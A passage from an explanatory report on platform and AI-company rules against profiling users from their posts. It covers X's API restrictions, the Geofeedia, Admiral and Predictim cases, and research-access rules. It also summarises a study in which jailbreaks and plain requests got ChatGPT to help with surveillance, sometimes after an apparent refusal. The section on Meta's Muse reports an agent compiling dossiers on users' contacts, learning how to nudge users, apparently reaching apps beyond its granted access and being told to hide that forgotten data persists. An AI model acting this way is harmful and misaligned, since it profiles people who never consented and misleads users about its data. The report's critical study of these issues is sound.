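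Many visa applicants could not make that argument, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not generally protect foreigners' property abroad from American searches. Agencies can also buy information instead of demanding it. Techdirt notes that ICE has bought phone location data from brokers, and government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* does not apply to data that anyone can buy.

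## Rules set by platforms and AI companies

American law leaves companies largely free to analyse public posts, but anyone who downloads posts through X's API must accept X's contract, which forbids some inferences that state privacy laws allow. AI companies have similar rules for their models. Each company decides what its rules mean and whether to act on a breach, and the person being profiled is not a party to the contract.

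### Twitter's rule on sensitive traits

Under X's *Restricted use cases*, developers must never "derive or infer" any of the following about a user, or keep a record of such a guess:

- health, such as a pregnancy
- debts and other money troubles
- politics
- race or ethnicity
- religion or philosophy of life
- sexuality and sex life
- membership of a trade union
- crimes the user has committed or been accused of

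Most of this list matches the GDPR's special categories of data. A developer breaks the rule as soon as its software infers that the woman in the invented example is pregnant, even if the developer never tells anyone.

Her age, interests and home address are not on the list. But X's developer agreement (2025) forbids using X's data to "derive or obtain non-public information of individual X users". Read literally, this rules out inferring her address and almost anything else about her.

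The rule has an exception for aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as usernames or user IDs. A researcher may count how many posts from a city each week mention feeling hopeless, but may not keep a list of the people who wrote them. The exception suits studies of flu or national suicide rates, but not most research on detecting depression, which gives each person a score. The rule has no exception for people who consent, so even a study of volunteers might need X's approval.

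The rule has become stricter. When Samaritans Radar scanned tweets for signs of distress in 2014, developers had only general guidance to respect users' reasonable expectations of privacy. In a letter to the US senator Chuck Grassley, Twitter (2018) said it had added explicit restrictions in June 2016. It described a ban on "targeting, segmenting, or profiling" people by sensitive traits. In a public post the next day, Twitter (2018) said it also prohibited inferring those traits.

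A separate rule protects pseudonyms by requiring developers to get a user's explicit consent before linking an account to a person, household or device, unless they use only information that the user would reasonably expect them to use for that purpose. Without consent, they may match their records to an account using public posts and biographies. An agent that identifies anonymous users relies on the same public information, so the protection depends heavily on what users would expect.

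### What X can check

Twitter told Grassley that it received about 1,000 applications a year for its main paid data products. Staff examined each applicant and its stated purpose, passed about 400 applications to a specialist team and rejected about 50. The approved purpose became part of the customer's contract.

This review depends on applicants telling the truth. If two companies downloaded the same million posts, one to count mentions of a shampoo and the other to find pregnant women, Twitter would see identical downloads, because the companies analyze the posts on their own computers.

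X can inspect a developer's records once a year, or more often if it has good reason to suspect a breach. It can also cut off access and demand proof that the developer has deleted the data. These are serious penalties for a business that depends on X, but X first has to find out about the breach.

Twitter said it had suspended more than 400,000 malicious applications between June 2017 and April 2018, mostly with the help of automated tools. It gave no figure for developers who had inferred sensitive traits, so the total is weak evidence of how it enforced this rule.

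### Geofeedia and the police

Geofeedia, a Chicago company, collected social media posts and their locations and sold police a tool for monitoring them. On 11 October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that police had used data from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram to track protesters in Ferguson, Missouri, and Baltimore, as Fortune (2016) reported. Police can use a map of posts sent from a demonstration to list its probable supporters, even if the posts don't mention their authors' politics.

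Facebook, which also owns Instagram, cut off Geofeedia's access after seeing the ACLU's findings. Twitter did the same on the day the report came out. The Hill's *Facebook, Twitter block surveillance tool* (2016) reports that Twitter already had a "longstanding rule" against selling its data for surveillance. Geofeedia had still been a commercial customer, and it took an outside organisation to expose what the company was selling. Motherboard reported that Denver's police had spent $30,000 on the tool that May.

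The ACLU also complained that neither Facebook nor Instagram had a public policy specifically banning developers from using their data for surveillance. The ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook and Instagram Publicly Prohibit Surveillance of Users Following Coalition Demands* reports that both later adopted one. Police could still read public posts themselves, but they had lost a tool that made it easy to follow a whole crowd.

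### Admiral and the price of car insurance

In November 2016 the British insurer Admiral planned to offer new drivers a discount if they let it analyse their Facebook accounts. According to IT Pro's *Facebook bars Admiral from analysing users' posts to price car insurance*, Admiral's app would have examined six months of posts and likes and cut the price by 5% to 15%. Admiral said there was a proven link between personality and driving.

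*Facebook stamps out Admiral's plan to analyse user data* (Glenday, 2016) reported that Admiral's app would favour people who wrote lists and arranged to meet friends at definite times. Exclamation marks and frequent use of "always" or "never" would count against a user.

Facebook blocked Admiral's plan to use Facebook data to price car insurance just before the launch. IBTimes UK's *Facebook blocks 'shambolic and intrusive' Admiral insurance discount tool* traces the decision to section 3.15 of Facebook's developer policy, which barred developers from using Facebook data to decide whether people were eligible for something. Admiral's app launched with what the company called "reduced functionality", according to Honest John's *Admiral barred from using Facebook to price car insurance* (2016). New drivers could log in with Facebook and share some details for a quicker, discounted quote.

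The psychologist David Stillwell, who had worked with Kosinski on the study of Facebook likes, defended the science in *There really is a link between your Facebook posts and your personality* (2016). As an example, he said that someone who likes white-water rafting and other high-adrenaline activities may be a higher risk.

Posts can be correlated with personality and still predict accidents poorly. Suppose posts have a correlation of 0.4 with carefulness, and carefulness has a correlation of 0.2 with accidents. If posts predict accidents only through carefulness, their correlation with accidents is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in accidents between drivers. An insurer with 100,000 customers might still profit from such a weak signal, but it would misjudge many individual drivers.

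Admiral's plan was voluntary and offered only discounts, which matter to young drivers because their premiums are high. But if most careful drivers accepted such an offer, insurers might start to treat refusal as a sign of a risky driver. Discounts for writing correct English could also disadvantage dyslexic drivers and recent immigrants, however well they drive.

### Predictim and the babysitters

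Two years later, a Californian start-up called Predictim offered to check babysitters' social media accounts for about $25. *The Washington Post* reported in November 2018 that its software rated each sitter's risk of drug abuse, bullying, harassment and having a "bad attitude". One mother's sitter scored two out of five for bullying and disrespect, but Predictim's report did not show which posts had caused this, so the mother could not tell whether the software had misread a joke or a film quotation.

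Predictim asked babysitters for consent, but warned them that the parent could not hire them until they agreed. A sitter who needed the job had little choice, much like a student who must make her account public to get a visa.

Facebook withdrew most of Predictim's access, and Twitter blocked the company from using its API, citing Twitter's ban on background checks. Predictim's chief executive replied that everyone looks people up online and that his company was only automating the process. But a parent who reads a sitter's posts can see the context and ask her about them, whereas Predictim gave the parent a number. The company suspended its launch that December.

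Facebook also said it would investigate whether Predictim was scraping its pages. Collecting pages with a browser is much harder for a platform to stop than API access, which it can end in minutes by cancelling the developer's key.

### The end of free access

In early 2023, Twitter ended the free API access that had made it popular with researchers. Approved academics had been able to download 10 million tweets a month. The new basic plan cost $100 a month and allowed 10,000 tweets, and the press reported that large-scale access started at $42,000 a month. Bagrow and colleagues used 30.9 million posts to study what friends' tweets reveal about a person. Collecting that many would have taken about three months under the old academic limit and more than 250 years on the basic plan.

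Reddit began charging for heavy API use that summer and cut off Pushshift, an archive many researchers relied on. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public Facebook and Instagram posts. It offered approved researchers a more tightly controlled replacement.

In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which Reuters reported in November 2023, researchers described 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Those most affected were probably the most likely to answer, so the survey can't measure what share of all research stopped. But many of the studies that inform public knowledge about inference used data that few universities could now afford.

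The restrictions protect users to some extent, since a student can no longer cheaply collect millions of tweets and leave them on an unprotected laptop. They protect users less from people who ignore the rules. X bans scraping and threatens developers who do it with permanent exclusion, but this is a weak threat to someone without a developer account. In January 2024, an American judge ruled that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out.

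X itself continues to make inferences about its users. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a May 2026 version of X's privacy policy. Under that policy, X infers people's age range, languages and interests, and may use sensitive personal information to make inferences where the law allows. A help page on X's legal grounds for using data lists "inferences about you" among the information X may share with business partners if the user consents.

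X's advertising rules are stricter than this policy. X's *Targeting of Sensitive Categories* bars advertisers from targeting people by health, politics, religion, sexual orientation or several other traits. It does not limit what X may infer about people for other purposes.

X also prohibits developers from using its posts to train large AI models, except Grok, the chatbot from X's sister company xAI. The restrictions therefore protect the commercial value of the posts as well as users' privacy.

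### Europe's duty to let researchers in

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. Article 40 covers research into systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or mental health. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. A team studying whether X's recommendations harm teenagers could qualify, but not a company that wanted to use the same posts to find depressed customers.

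The European Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches, which concerned its blue checkmarks, its public archive of advertisements and its failure to give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping this data and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. In October 2025, the Commission had reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were also making access too difficult.

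Under X's developer agreement of October 2025, these researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, and they may not share it with anyone outside the approved project, apart from regulators and others whom the law allows. This makes a leak like EU DisinfoLab's less likely. It also means that another team must apply separately before it can check a result, and some of the posts may have disappeared by the time X approves the application.

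A duty to give researchers access can conflict with a ban on profiling. To find out whether a platform shows gambling ads to people with depression, a researcher may need to estimate which users are depressed. Secure storage and a narrow purpose reduce the study's danger, but the researcher would still be making the inference that X's rule forbids.

### What users can hide

Since June 2025 Reddit has let people hide some or all of their posts and comments from their profile page. This makes it harder for a suspicious colleague, for example, to read years of someone's comments by clicking on their username. The comments remain in the discussions where people posted them, so search engines can still find them, and the setting doesn't affect old archives. Moderators can still see a user's full history for 28 days after that person posts in their forum.

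The feature also has a drawback for other users, because reading someone's history is one of the few ways to spot a bot or scammer.

In March 2025, a few months after angry protests over a dataset of a million of its posts, Bluesky proposed letting users attach a machine-readable signal to their accounts. The signal would state whether they agreed to four kinds of reuse: training generative AI, copying posts to other networks, including them in bulk datasets, and archiving them. The proposal resembles robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages.

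Compliance with the signal would be voluntary, and the person most determined to profile a user is the least likely to respect it. It could still influence researchers, journals and companies that care about their reputation. A researcher could no longer argue that a user who had opted out had never objected. But the four categories do not distinguish between contributing to a dataset and being profiled from it. A user might be happy to have her posts in a dataset on slang but not want anyone to guess her religion from them.

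X users can protect their accounts or delete their posts. Developers must remove deleted posts within 24 hours if X or the author asks in writing, but to ask, an author has to know which developers have a copy.

### AI companies' rules on profiling

A scraper can avoid a platform's rules but may still need a language model to interpret the posts. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to profile or monitor people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They also prohibit classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits tracking someone's location, emotional state or communications without consent.

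Unlike X, an AI company can see the request as well as the data, which helps it enforce such rules. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China after their operators used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights protests.

An AI model often can't tell who is asking. A woman might paste in her own comments to find out what they reveal, and a stalker might paste in the same comments with the same request. Refusing both requests would stop her from protecting herself, but answering both would help the stalker. A user's assurances are little help because they can be false, as the claim of consent in the Zurich experiment was.

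Earlier tests found that models seldom refused to infer traits from posts. Refusals are even less of an obstacle with downloadable models, because people can run these models without company monitoring and can often retrain them not to refuse.

### Surveillance requests to ChatGPT

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responded to 110 requests for help with surveillance. Hussain ran the tests on the free public website between March and May 2026, without logging in. Half of the requests were in plain language, and half were jailbreaks, which use a fictional story, a false claim of authority or some other trick to get around a model's safeguards.

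| Requests | Answers with substantive help |
|---|---|
| Plain requests, first attempt | 33 of 55 (60.0%) |
| Jailbreaks | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| Both groups together | 73 of 110 (66.4%) |
| Targeting individuals, from both groups | 12 of 17 (70.6%) |
| Inferring private traits, from both groups | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

When ChatGPT declined a plain request, Hussain tried again with a standard jailbreak text in front of it. Eight more requests then succeeded.

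The 70.6% figure for individual targeting is based on 17 requests for help with profiling, locating or identifying people, some worded plainly and others using jailbreaks. One researcher judged that 12 of the answers gave substantive help. A different judgement on one answer would have changed the figure by about six percentage points.

Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to bring out a range of harmful answers, and states that they are not a representative sample, so the study does not measure how often ChatGPT helps ordinary users who want to spy on someone. The study also did not test whether the advice would have worked on a real person, or whether a web search would have turned up the same information. ChatGPT's public website does not show the exact model version, and newer models have since come out.

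The plain requests are the most worrying part of the study because more than half succeeded at the first attempt, without any trickery. Two AI models agreed with the human judgements on 84.5% to 95.5% of the answers, depending on the model and its instructions.

Counting refusals can miss some of the harm. In a few cases, ChatGPT said it would not help and then supplied code for a narrower version of the task. Two automated classifiers from earlier safety research gave these answers low scores for harm. A company that relied on such tools would record these answers as successful refusals even though the user had received working code.

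Rules on surveillance requests are hard to enforce because many of these requests have legitimate uses. Journalists, police officers and stalkers may all want to know who runs an account. Hussain argues that the main danger is aggregation, because a chatbot can gather scattered technical knowledge, adapt it to a particular case and answer follow-up questions. In the study, ChatGPT helped with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, the highest share of any category, which indirectly supports this argument.

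### Muse and the people its users know

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an AI agent that works for its user across email, messages, Instagram and other services. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for the user. To do this well, it keeps notes about the people in the user's life.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the agent's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. Every hour, Muse updates its pages on the user and on people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read. These pages record how the user met each person, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) reported that WIRED found the same system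 of hourly updates.

Muse also infers things that nobody has told it. Its instructions are to look for goals that the user has "not said out loud" and to learn which prompts work best. In one example from the instructions, a user responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. This knowledge could help someone who wants to exercise more, but it would also help a company manipulate them.

Meta did not dispute the findings. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", to be helpful. The company says users decide how much access Muse has and can tell it to forget things. It also says it does not share the data with its advertising system or with other people's agents, but does use lessons from Muse's conversations, without identifying details, to improve the product.

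Meta's defence has some merit. A human assistant would also remember that the user's sister is vegetarian and not speaking to her cousin, and few people would call that surveillance. Meta's system is also more open than most advertising systems because users can read the files.

The defence does not help the sister, who may never have used Muse. Her brother has the controls, so she can't see her page, correct it or tell Muse to forget her. What she told him in confidence reaches Meta's computers because he connected his inbox, much as a friend's public reply can reveal someone else's news. TIME put the number of users at 4 million in early October. If each user's agent kept pages on only 30 people, there would be 120 million pages, many about people who had never agreed to this.

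The control is incomplete even for the user, because asking Muse to forget something does not necessarily erase the message that mentioned it. TIME also found an instruction not to point this out.

The pages may also contain mistakes. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) relays a Reuters report on Meta employees' complaints about Muse. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she did not recall giving it access to other apps. It told another the balances of two bank accounts when he was asking about fishing weather.

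A member of Meta's AI team said that Muse appeared to be hallucinating, or making things up, and that it tended to do so about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security. A spokesperson said of the Signal messages that Android users must opt in before an app can read their notifications. Meta also said that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one. But if the agent invented a debt or a quarrel on a contact's page, the contact would have no way of finding out.

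Meta launched Muse in the UK in November 2026 and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which had criticised Samaritans Radar. The ICO told Meta before the launch that both users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data, according to its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Muse's existing controls are for users and do not give their contacts that ability.
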